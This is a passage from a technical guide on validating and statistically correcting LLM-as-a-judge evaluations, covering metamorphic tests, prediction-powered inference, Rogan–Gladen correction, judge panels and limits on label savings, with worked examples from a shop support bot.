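Testers can also apply metamorphic relations to judges. For example, they can swap two answers to look for position bias, or make an answer worse on purpose and check that its score falls. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) used the second method at IBM in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*, producing three versions of each piece of work, from good to bad. They made the worse versions by using weaker models, planting errors, or making a model favour less likely words. They scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it rated the better version strictly higher, so a judge that gives everything the same rating gets zero.

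IBM used the method to find judge set-ups that scored above 0.9 on some coding tasks, where earlier ones had scored below 0.7. People didn't have to rank the versions, but other language models removed any sets in which quality didn't seem to fall as intended. The test therefore measures agreement with those models as well as with the planned order.

One fixed set of relations doesn't suit every judge. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) has Claude Opus 5 design the relations for each judge from the judge's instructions, its code, some typical inputs and six general requirements. One requirement is monotonicity, meaning a score should move in the right direction when the quality it measures changes. The model works out what the judge must be able to do, then writes recipes that each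 specify a change to a text and the expected effect on the score.

For a toxicity judge, one recipe adds an insult without any swear words. The model took a neutral report about a neighbourhood programme and added that the local association functions "at roughly the level of a daycare room". The relation is:

score with the insult ≥ score without it − ε

ε is a small allowance for random variation. The relation catches a judge that rates the insulting version as less toxic. However, a judge that misses the insult and gives both versions the same score passes, so this relation can't show that a judge recognises insults.

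For each recipe, a panel of three GPT-5.2 verdicts decides whether the recipe fits the judge's purpose. The panel then examines ten texts made from it, and decides whether each text contains the intended change and whether the expected effect applies. A recipe enters the test suite if at least six of the ten texts pass. Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the Judge Reliability Harness, which applies a fixed set of recipes, on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity:

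| | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that fit the judge | 108 | 25 |
| Recipes that passed all checks | 77 | 21 |
| Recipes that found a fault | 31 | 10 |

SANE's advantage is in the number and range of its recipes. It found faults in all five judges, including the professionalism and toxicity judges, where the harness found none. But only 40% of SANE's validated recipes found a fault, compared with 48% of the harness's. A recipe needed only one failed text to count as finding a fault, and each judge scored each text only once, so some of these faults may be chance variation in the scores that exceeded ε.

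The best evidence for SANE comes from human labels it never used. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by how often they passed the faithfulness tests, and again by how well they separated faithful summaries from unfaithful ones in a human-labelled dataset. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness, where 1 would mean identical rankings. SANE had 165 test cases and the harness had 55, so the harness's ranking was less precise. Ludwick and Hsiao made no such comparison for the other four kinds of judge, and the evidence that those tests are valid comes from GPT-5.2.

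### Testing whether a judge knows the labels

A judge can respond correctly to every change in a text and still put the line between pass and fail in the wrong place. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which tests whether a judge can assign the right labels even when the tester doesn't have them. It adapts a cryptographic technique in which one party shows that it knows something by answering random challenges.

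The algorithm assumes that every item has one of two labels, determined by a rubric of yes/no criteria and a rule for combining them. Suppose the shop's criteria are that a reply gives the 30-day window and that it links to the returns page, and the rule is that a reply must meet both to pass. The judge and a verifier, which can be a program or another model, have the criteria. The judge also claims to have the combining rule.

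Suppose the bot's reply gives the right window but no link. The judge labels it a fail and has to produce a similar reply that also gives the right window without a link. Once the judge has committed to its new reply, the verifier chooses at random whether to check that both replies get the same result on every criterion, or that each relevant part of the original has a counterpart in the new reply that gets the same results. The test of that item ends if the judge fails a round, and the item counts as a success if the judge passes every round. The share of successes across all items shows how far to trust the judge.

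A judge that doesn't know the labels can prepare for one of the two challenges but not both. De Wynter puts its chance of passing r rounds at (1/4)^r, or about 1.6% for three rounds. If the random choice of challenge were the only obstacle, the chance would be 1/2 per round, or 12.5% for three, so the lower figure also assumes that the judge needs luck within each round.

In the first experiment, the items were strings of zeros and ones, with criteria such as whether a string has an even number of ones. A decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, succeeded on 100% of items that followed the rubric it had learned and 4.8% of items that followed a different one. But it labelled only 62.2% of the first group correctly, where guessing would give 50%, so a high success rate doesn't guarantee accurate labels. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on 81.3% of the first group and 28.0% of the second. The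 second figure is far more than 1.6%, though o3-mini may have known some of those labels.

The second experiment used chatbot replies in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. GPT-4.1, acting as both judge and verifier, succeeded on about 87% of items with the intended rubric, and its labels matched those of native speakers 76.3% of the time. It succeeded on about 1% with a nearly unrelated rubric that included a requirement for replies to be in Dutch. A small Qwen model that is weak in West Frisian succeeded on about 35% even with the intended rubric.

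The success rate thus separated a competent judge from a weak one, but the experiment still depended on labels, because de Wynter used them to choose the prompts. Because the same model plays both roles, the verifier may also accept the judge's misreadings of the rubric. De Wynter acknowledges that the algorithm can't detect a bad rubric. If the shop's rubric asks only that a reply state a return window, a judge can pass every challenge and still approve a reply that says "60 days".

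## Correcting judge scores with human labels

If a judge passes 78% of the support bot's replies, the shop still doesn't know how many replies are correct. Staff can grade a random sample of the replies the judge has graded, called the calibration set. Comparing their grades with the judge's shows how often the judge passes wrong replies and fails correct ones, and the developer can use those error rates to adjust the pass rate. The adjustment can show that about 72% of the replies are correct, but not which ones the judge misgraded.

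### Working back from the judge's pass rate

Let θ be the true share of correct replies, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the correct replies and a share 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so its expected pass rate is:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, for which p = 0.6θ + 0.3. If 50 of 100 replies are correct, this judge passes 45 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones, for a score of 60%. If the bot improves by 10 points, to 60% correct, the score rises by only 6 points, to 66%.

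The same judge gives a score of 30% to a bot that is always wrong and 90% to one that is always right. It overrates bots that are less than 75% correct and underrates better ones. At 75%, its errors cancel out because it wrongly fails 7.5% of all replies and wrongly passes another 7.5%.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

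θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A reported 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%. The formula requires q₀ + q₁ to be greater than 1. A judge that passes everything has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the small denominator magnifies errors in the estimates of p, q₀ and q₁.

If the judge's error rates are the same for two versions of the bot, uncorrected scores still rank the versions correctly but understate the difference between them. The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ, as they did in the earlier example of a judge that passed most of the wrong replies that cited a section of the returns policy.

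### Why more judge calls don't help much

The corrected figure is uncertain because the judge has graded a limited number of replies and because the developer has estimated q₀ and q₁ from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues include both in the variance of the estimate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct replies in the calibration set. A 95% confidence interval is a range built to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also add two imaginary verdicts, one right and one wrong, to the counts behind q₀ and q₁, which makes the interval more reliable when there are few labels.

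For the judge above, with a reported score of 60%, 1,000 judged replies and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With an unlimited number of judged replies, the margin is still about 9 points. Having people label 200 random replies and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 7 points, so here the corrected score is less precise than an estimate from human labels alone.

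Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the labels alone. If q₀ and q₁ both equal q and judge calls are unlimited, the condition for a large calibration set is:

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

A judge that is right on 90% of correct replies and 90% of wrong ones meets the condition only if the bot's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time on both kinds of reply never meets it. The researchers estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes and found that none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

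They also give a rule for dividing the labels between correct and wrong replies:

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)] × m₁

The developer starts with a pilot of ten correct and ten wrong replies to get rough error rates, then applies the rule to the rest of the budget. Suppose the judge passes 84% of replies, which for this judge implies that 90% are correct, and the shop has a budget for 200 labels. The rule allocates these to 150 correct replies and 50 wrong ones. With unlimited judge calls, the margin is then 7.5 points, compared with 8.9 for an equal split.

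However, staff can't know that a reply is wrong until they have labelled it, so finding 50 wrong replies when only 10% are wrong takes about 500 labels. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 wrong replies and give a margin of 7.4 points, slightly better than the rule gives. The rule assumes that both error rates are close to zero. It is more useful to a team that already has labelled replies to choose from.

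The correction also works for judges with more than two grades, but the number of error rates grows quickly. A judge with six grades has 30, since it can mistake each grade for any of the five others. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge grading 1,000 items on a review scale, where 200 items deserved "accept". The judge gave that grade to about 157, and the corrected estimate was 195.

### Prediction-powered inference

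Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled items to the judge's average on the unlabelled ones:

estimate = judge's mean on unlabelled items + (human mean − judge's mean on labelled items)

For example, the judge passes 78% of 10,000 unlabelled replies. On another 200 replies, staff pass 70% and the judge passes 76%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on those 200, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 0.78 + (0.70 − 0.76) = 0.72.

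This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the 200 replies are a random sample of the same kind of replies as the 10,000. It is more precise when the difference between the judge's and the staff's scores varies less from reply to reply. With ratings from 1 to 10, correcting a judge that always scored exactly one point too high would take hardly any labels, while correcting one that scored some replies two points too high and others two points too low would take many.

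With a poor judge, PPI can be less precise than the labels alone. A later version, PPI++, addresses this by giving the judge's scores an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on unlabelled items − judge's mean on labelled items)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The developer calculates the best weight from the labelled items. This weight is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the human labels closely. With enough labels, PPI++ is at least as precise as using the labels alone.

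To compare the methods on the shop's figures, suppose that staff passed 140 of the 200 shared replies, and that the judge passed 132 of those and 20 of the other 60:

| Method | Estimated share correct | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 replies | 78.0% | ±0.8 |
| 200 human labels alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 73.3% | ±7.1 |
| PPI | 72.0% | ±5.2 |
| PPI++, with λ = 0.69 | 71.4% | ±4.8 |

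The judge's scores alone give by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin covers only chance variation in which replies the judge graded, not the judge's bias. A larger test would shrink the margin without removing the bias.

A judge that gives ratings can rank replies well but use the scale differently from people. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), van der Laan and van der Laan use the labelled items to convert the judge's scores to the human scale before applying PPI. With a straight-line conversion, the result is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. They also tried a step-shaped conversion, which requires only that a higher judge score never maps to a lower human score. This can help if the judge compresses one end of the scale.

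### Precision or protection against change

The ranking in the table holds beyond this example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that, for pass/fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance of any standard estimator that uses the same data. In the paper's simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

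The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the 70% pass rate that staff gave a random sample, which is direct evidence about the bot. This is a disadvantage when the sample comes from the replies under test, but an advantage when it comes from somewhere else.

Suppose the shop labels replies from last month's bot, which was 75% correct, and then tests a new version that is only 50% correct. The judge has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 for both. Its errors cancelled out on the old bot, so PPI makes no correction and estimates 60% for the new one. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with the same labels, gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that held accuracy at 50% on the test items and varied it from 25% to 75% on the calibration items. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen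 stayed unbiased.

That protection works only if the judge's error rates stay the same when the bot changes, and they may not if the new bot shares more mistakes with the judge. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long replies, which takes more labels. If staff can label a fresh random sample from every version, the shop doesn't need the protection and can use PPI++, which is more precise. The old labels are then most useful for a quick check between full tests.

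All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so labelling mistakes carry over into the corrected score.

### High agreement and reversed rankings

Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees with people most of the time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that such a judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Their proof concerns questions with two possible answers, which the judge marks by comparing each model's answer with its own. It assumes that every model correctly answers all the questions the judge would, plus some others. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the models that get more questions right score lower.

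In a made-up case, the judge can answer 80 of 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the judge's 80 questions | 80 | 80 |
| Correct on the other 20 | 5 | 15 |
| True score | 85 | 95 |
| Score from the judge | 95 | 85 |

On the other 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers wrong and gives credit for the models' wrong answers, which always match its own. The better model therefore loses more points, even though 80% of the judge's verdicts are right for both models. Because the judge passes every wrong answer, its specificity is zero and q₀ + q₁ is below 1. A calibration set would show this problem, but an agreement figure of 80% would not.

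Real models don't overlap this neatly, but the rankings still come out wrong. The researchers took Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU and simulated better models by correcting some of its mistakes. Using GPT-4's answers as the key, 84% of which were right, put these models badly out of order. Grading the ten best real models with Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions, also put them badly out of order.

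Dorner and colleagues also calculated that if agreement is r, the judge's score for a model can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. At 85% agreement, one model could score 15 points too high and another 15 points too low, so only a true difference of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. A developer comparing two models that are 2 points apart would need agreement above 99% for both. These are worst cases, and most judges will do better, but a developer can't tell which ones from the agreement figure alone.

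### At most twice the labels

Once a developer accepts that the judge needs correcting, the remaining benefit is that fewer items need human labels. Dorner and colleagues showed that this benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels when a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. For pass/fail verdicts:

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)(q₀ + q₁ − 1)² / [p(1 − p)]

Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If ρ² is 0.4, for instance, 100 human labels with unlimited judge verdicts are as informative as about 167 without them.

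The limit applies to every method that meets the following conditions:

- People and the judge both give pass/fail verdicts.
- The labelled items are a random sample from the same source as the rest.
- The method uses only the verdicts, without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the content of each item.
- The method is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are.

The researchers then considered a judge that is right at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

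A bot with 90 correct replies out of 100 and a judge with 90% agreement illustrate the reason. The judge makes ten errors, which could fall in different ways:

| The judge's ten errors | ρ² | Value of 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 10 correct replies | 0.44 | 180 |
| Fails 5 correct replies and passes 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 125 |
| Passes all 10 wrong replies | None, as it passes everything | 100 |

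Wrong replies are rare when a bot is good, so a judge that makes as many errors as the bot can't identify them reliably. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong reply, but half of the replies it marks wrong are correct. The factor comes close to two only when the bot is nearly perfect and all the judge's errors are false alarms.

Savings in practice were usually smaller. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the calculated factor stayed below two except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even in some cases where the judge was the stronger model, such as GPT-4 judging Llama 3 70B. Having the judge give its confidence as a probability instead of a yes or no raised the savings slightly. PPI with such scores is still limited to a factor of two under a similar condition.

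### How a judge can escape the limit

The factor-two limit no longer applies when the judge makes fewer errors in judging than the bot makes in answering. If the judge makes half as many errors as the bot, the limit for PPI rises from two to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises to twenty. The actual saving may be lower, depending on the correlation.

The most practical way to raise the correlation between judge scores and human labels is to give the judge the policy or a reference answer. If a judge with the policy grades 98% of correct replies and 98% of wrong replies correctly, and 80% of the bot's replies are correct, the squared correlation (ρ²) is about 0.88. Each human label is then worth up to 8.5 labels used without the judge.

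A developer can also avoid this limit by testing a weak bot with a strong judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that companies deploy weaker models to save money, so this case is common enough to matter. But the judge's advantage shrinks as the bot improves. A judge that agrees with human labels 95% of the time is more accurate than a bot that gets 80% right, but no more accurate than one that gets 95% right.

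Cleverer sampling might also reduce the number of human labels needed, for instance by dividing items into groups by how reliable the judge is on them and correcting each group separately. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, this rarely cut that number by more than half for the strongest models.

### How often uncorrected intervals miss the truth

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 at 21 levels of true accuracy, with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels in each test. At all but a few levels, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every level.

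Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, compared Claude Opus 4's answers with those of three other models, using 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair. The researchers used the human votes on a random 10% of comparisons as the calibration set and repeated this 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate.

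PPI++ intervals had close to the intended coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true value, but were 76 to 96 points wide. A simple average of the 41 to 49 human labels per pair would have an interval roughly 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so the judges appear to have saved no labels in this test. That is unsurprising, since q₀ + q₁ was only 1.14 in half the combinations and at most 1.46.

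Many researchers run significance tests on judge scores, for example to decide whether one version of a system is better than another. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons in which both versions were equally good but the judge was biased. A sound test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, but with pass/fail verdicts and a judge whose κ was 0.81, usually considered excellent agreement, the rate reached about 37%. On a five-point scale, false positives were most likely when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

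High agreement probably makes this worse because an accurate judge's scores contain less random variation, so a small, consistent preference for one version is more likely to look like a real difference. Arawjo chose the simulated judges' biases, so the rates show what can happen, not how often it happens in published work. After correction with PPI, the false-positive rate stayed close to 5%.

A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo gives an example with simulated scores in which a developer tells a system to write more plainly. This makes its feedback shorter, but the judge prefers long feedback. On a 25-point scale, the judge rates the new version 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval of −1.15 to 0.98. The judge's agreement with 15 human labels per version is high, at 0.83. Correcting the scores with these labels gives a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to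 2.32. The true gain built into the simulation was 1.5. The developer can make this correction without knowing that length was the problem.

### Too few labels

The guarantees for PPI++ assume a large calibration set. With a small one, the estimated weight λ is unreliable, and earlier work that Arawjo cites found that PPI can be less accurate than using the human labels alone. Arawjo's software therefore reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each version. The Rogan–Gladen correction also does badly with few labels, and was still considerably biased with about 20 in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

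If a judge matches every human label, PPI treats it as flawless, even when the labelled set is small. But a judge that errs on 10% of items would match all 30 labels in a set of 30 about 4% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to the labelled set, one that the judge wrongly passed and one that it wrongly failed. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval.

As in Wahi's tuning, a judge looks better than it is when tested on the labels used to tune its prompt, so a correction based on those labels is too small. This happens even if someone only glances at the disagreements and makes a small change to the prompt. Arawjo recommends setting aside separate labels for tuning before anyone looks at the data.

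*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for small calibration sets. It estimates the bot's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. These ranges narrow as labels accumulate. The restriction adds a small bias but reduces random variation.

On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe replies, the method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence and handles each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. If the ranges are wrong, they cause a bias that more data doesn't remove,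 so the method is a better choice for 50 labels than for 5,000.

### When the judge adds almost nothing

For a limited number of judge scores, Arawjo uses this formula for the number of human labels that a corrected test is worth:

effective labels = labels / [1 − ρ²(1 − labels/total items)]

With 50 human labels, 1,000 items and a squared correlation (ρ²) of 0.4 between judge scores and human labels, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 81 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.57 on average in simulations. At 0.2, the multiplier was as low as 1.06 in the worst setting, and Arawjo considers judges below 0.2 not worth using. A ρ² of 0.2 corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.43, and Norman and colleagues' 21 judges had κ values between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench. The comparison is rough because MT-Bench allows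 ties, but it suggests that even good judges save few labels when predicting human preferences.

In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) found an even weaker relationship. They used US workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks in the workers' own occupations, on a nine-point scale where 7 or more meant usable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of 4,501 responses. Across 33 judge set-ups, the share accepted ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Opus and a specially trained judge each picked the better of two responses about 60% of the time, but the trained judge accepted about 90% of responses.

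Correction with human labels removed almost all of the average bias, but so did replacing every judge score with a constant based on the labels. An unbiased average is therefore no evidence that the judge contributed anything. After correction, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, so they can reduce the standard error by at most 4.3%, equivalent to about 9% more labels. In Lyu and Thompson's main test, the typical reduction in standard error was zero, and the intervals were wider than with human labels alone.

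Each response had only one rating, so disagreement among workers may partly explain why the 8.5% is so low, but that doesn't make the judge any more useful for estimating what workers would accept.

The correction also has to be applied to the figure the developer will report. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave ratings only 0.12 points too high on average, but accepted 78.4% of responses because its ratings clustered near the acceptance threshold of 7. When Lyu and Thompson corrected the judges' ratings and then counted those of 7 or more, the typical error in the acceptance share was still 10.7 percentage points. Correcting the acceptance share directly reduced that error to 0.1 percentage points or less.

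*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing human ratings with a model's when the quality being rated is well defined and errors have limited consequences. For safety and mental health, it treats expert ratings as the standard.

The shop can use the correlation to plan its labelling. Suppose about 80% of the bot's replies are correct and the developer wants to know the share to within 3 points either way. With unlimited judge calls and the best correction, the formulas give these budgets:

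| ρ² | Example | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No useful judge | 683 |
| 0.085 | The best judge in Lyu and Thompson's study | 625 |
| 0.2 | Arawjo's lower threshold | 546 |
| 0.4 | Arawjo's recommended minimum | 410 |
| 0.5 | The factor-two limit | 342 |
| 0.88 | A judge with the policy that is right 98% of the time | 82 |

At one minute per label, a judge at Arawjo's recommended minimum would reduce labeling time for each test from over eleven hours to just under seven. A judge with the policy would reduce it to less than an hour and a half, if it is that accurate on the bot's own replies. The shop also needs labels to check that accuracy, and 82 replies would include only about 16 wrong ones, too few to show whether the judge catches 98% of them or 85%.

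## Panels, in-house judges and changes of judge model

Labelling is expensive, so a team may first try to improve verdicts by taking a majority vote among several judges. Suppose three judges each misgrade 20% of replies, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of replies) or when all three are (0.2³ = 0.8%), so it misgrades 10.4%. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority still misgrades 20%, and the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

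A panel of small models can also be cheaper than one large judge. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single frontier model at as little as a seventh of the cost.

### What nine judges are worth

Real panels fall between the two extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had answered each item, and their most common answer counted as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about this many independent ones:

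k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

With a correlation (φ) of 0.391 between judges, the nine judges gave as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/φ, or 2.6. A test on answer pairs from RewardBench gave a similar figure of 2.0.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to the better judges hardly helped.

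But a developer needs labels to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Kohli uses the same point to reconcile the result with the 2024 study, which compared its panel with the average judge. A panel therefore helps a team avoid relying on a poor judge, but a team that has labels may do as well by using them to pick a good one. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

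### When most of the judges are too lenient

A majority vote can't remove an error that most of the judges make. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models.

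Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would still agree with people 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected the largest share of the valid feedback (16.2%).

The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table gives the largest error for any labelled model, except in the last two rows, which are averages over different choices of labelled models.

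| Method | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing unreadable verdicts | 4.8 |
| Minority veto: four votes out of 14 are enough to reject | 2.8 |
| Regression, no labelled models | 15.8 |
| Regression, five labelled models | 1.2 |

The first majority vote did badly partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or in the wrong format. The veto was much less sensitive to missing verdicts, but the researchers needed labels to find the best number of votes, which was four.

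The veto's estimate is good mainly because its errors cancel out. It passed 69% of the invalid feedback and rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. With 7.5% of items invalid, it wrongly passes about 5% of all items and wrongly rejects about 4%, so the number it rejects is nearly the number that are invalid. But almost two thirds of the items it rejects are valid. That is acceptable for comparing models, but a developer who used the rejected items as a list of bugs to fix would waste most of the effort. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it.

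The regression estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity together with each model's share of valid feedback, much like a Rogan–Gladen correction for many judges at once. It matched the veto with one labelled model and did better with more. Its average error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it looks, because calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one to test. The average is over six such tests, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six results. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each model matches the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points.

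### Requiring every run to agree

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 evaluators, judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a reply that breaks off. Analysts review what the evaluators flag and decide whether to change the product. When a second judge re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of testing, it disagreed with 94%.

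When failures are rare, even an accurate judge is likely to raise more false alarms than it catches real failures. If 10 of 10,000 replies are bad and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, analysts get about 100 false alarms and at most 10 real failures.

The team made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** An evaluator runs the same judge up to five times on a reply and flags it only if every run fails it. It stops at the first pass, so most replies need only one call.
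- **Choice of model.** Each evaluator uses whichever of three models suited its task best.
- **Softer rubrics.** The judge fails a reply only for a clear, serious failure. The old rule on praise failed any reply with three praising phrases close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching.

On 2,482 invented test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the number of real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were real failures, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The team checked the 88 flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the original 4,002, so it may have overlooked some real failures in the first count. If all 43 had been among the original flags, precision would still have started at only 1.1%. More seriously, the team chose its settings on these same cases, so precision on new ones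 may be lower.

Rohlfs and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the rubrics, and repeated runs were probably not the main cause. For three of the evaluators, going from one run to three without other changes cut flags by about 40% on average. Three runs would have removed nearly all of a judge's false alarms if they were independent from run to run, so most must recur. Five evaluators use a single run, including the one for reading level, whose flag rate fell from 11.28% to zero. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were broken or cut-off replies, which code can often detect without a judge.

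Under MagicSchool's rule, one judge's pass is enough to clear a reply, which is the reverse of the minority veto. The rule suits a team with too many flags to review, while a veto suits a team whose judges miss too many bad replies. The shop could use both, with a veto for the 30-day limit and MagicSchool's rule for tone.

### Testing for missed failures with invented cases

Requiring every run to fail can also hide real failures. MagicSchool checked for this with 570 severe cases, 12 to 79 per evaluator. The team listed the failures each evaluator should catch and used models to draft user messages, which people then reviewed. For most kinds of failure, the team prompted a model to produce the bad reply. Commercial models refused to write realistic failures on subjects such as self-harm, so the team wrote those itself with help from the model WizardLM. A person reviewed every case, and the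 team dropped any that seemed borderline or on which people and model judges disagreed.

After the changes, every evaluator caught all of its severe cases, including one that had previously caught only 73.3%. The team also used the set to help choose rubrics. It rejected one draft of the student-safety rubric because the draft passed a reply that answered a homework question but ignored the student's remark that everything was falling apart.

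Invented cases let a team test failures that are too rare to collect from real use, and they show when a change stops a judge from catching something obvious. They can't show what share of real failures a judge misses, because the team decides which failures to include and how obvious they are. MagicSchool's selection made the set easier still by excluding failures that model judges overlook. It would have dropped the 26% of invalid feedback that every judge missed in the Singapore study. With only 12 cases, a perfect result is also compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5% on failures of the same kind.

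Precision on invented cases also doesn't carry over to real traffic. MagicSchool designed its 2,482 cases to provoke failures. If failures were ten times rarer in ordinary use and false alarms stayed as common, precision would be about 9% instead of 49%.

### When the vendor changes the judge

One day the pass rate of MagicSchool's factual-accuracy evaluator fell from 97% to 11%. The team had to investigate to find out that the vendor had upgraded the judge model and that the replies were no worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested five version changes on a fixed set of essays, and each made the judge more lenient or more severe, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

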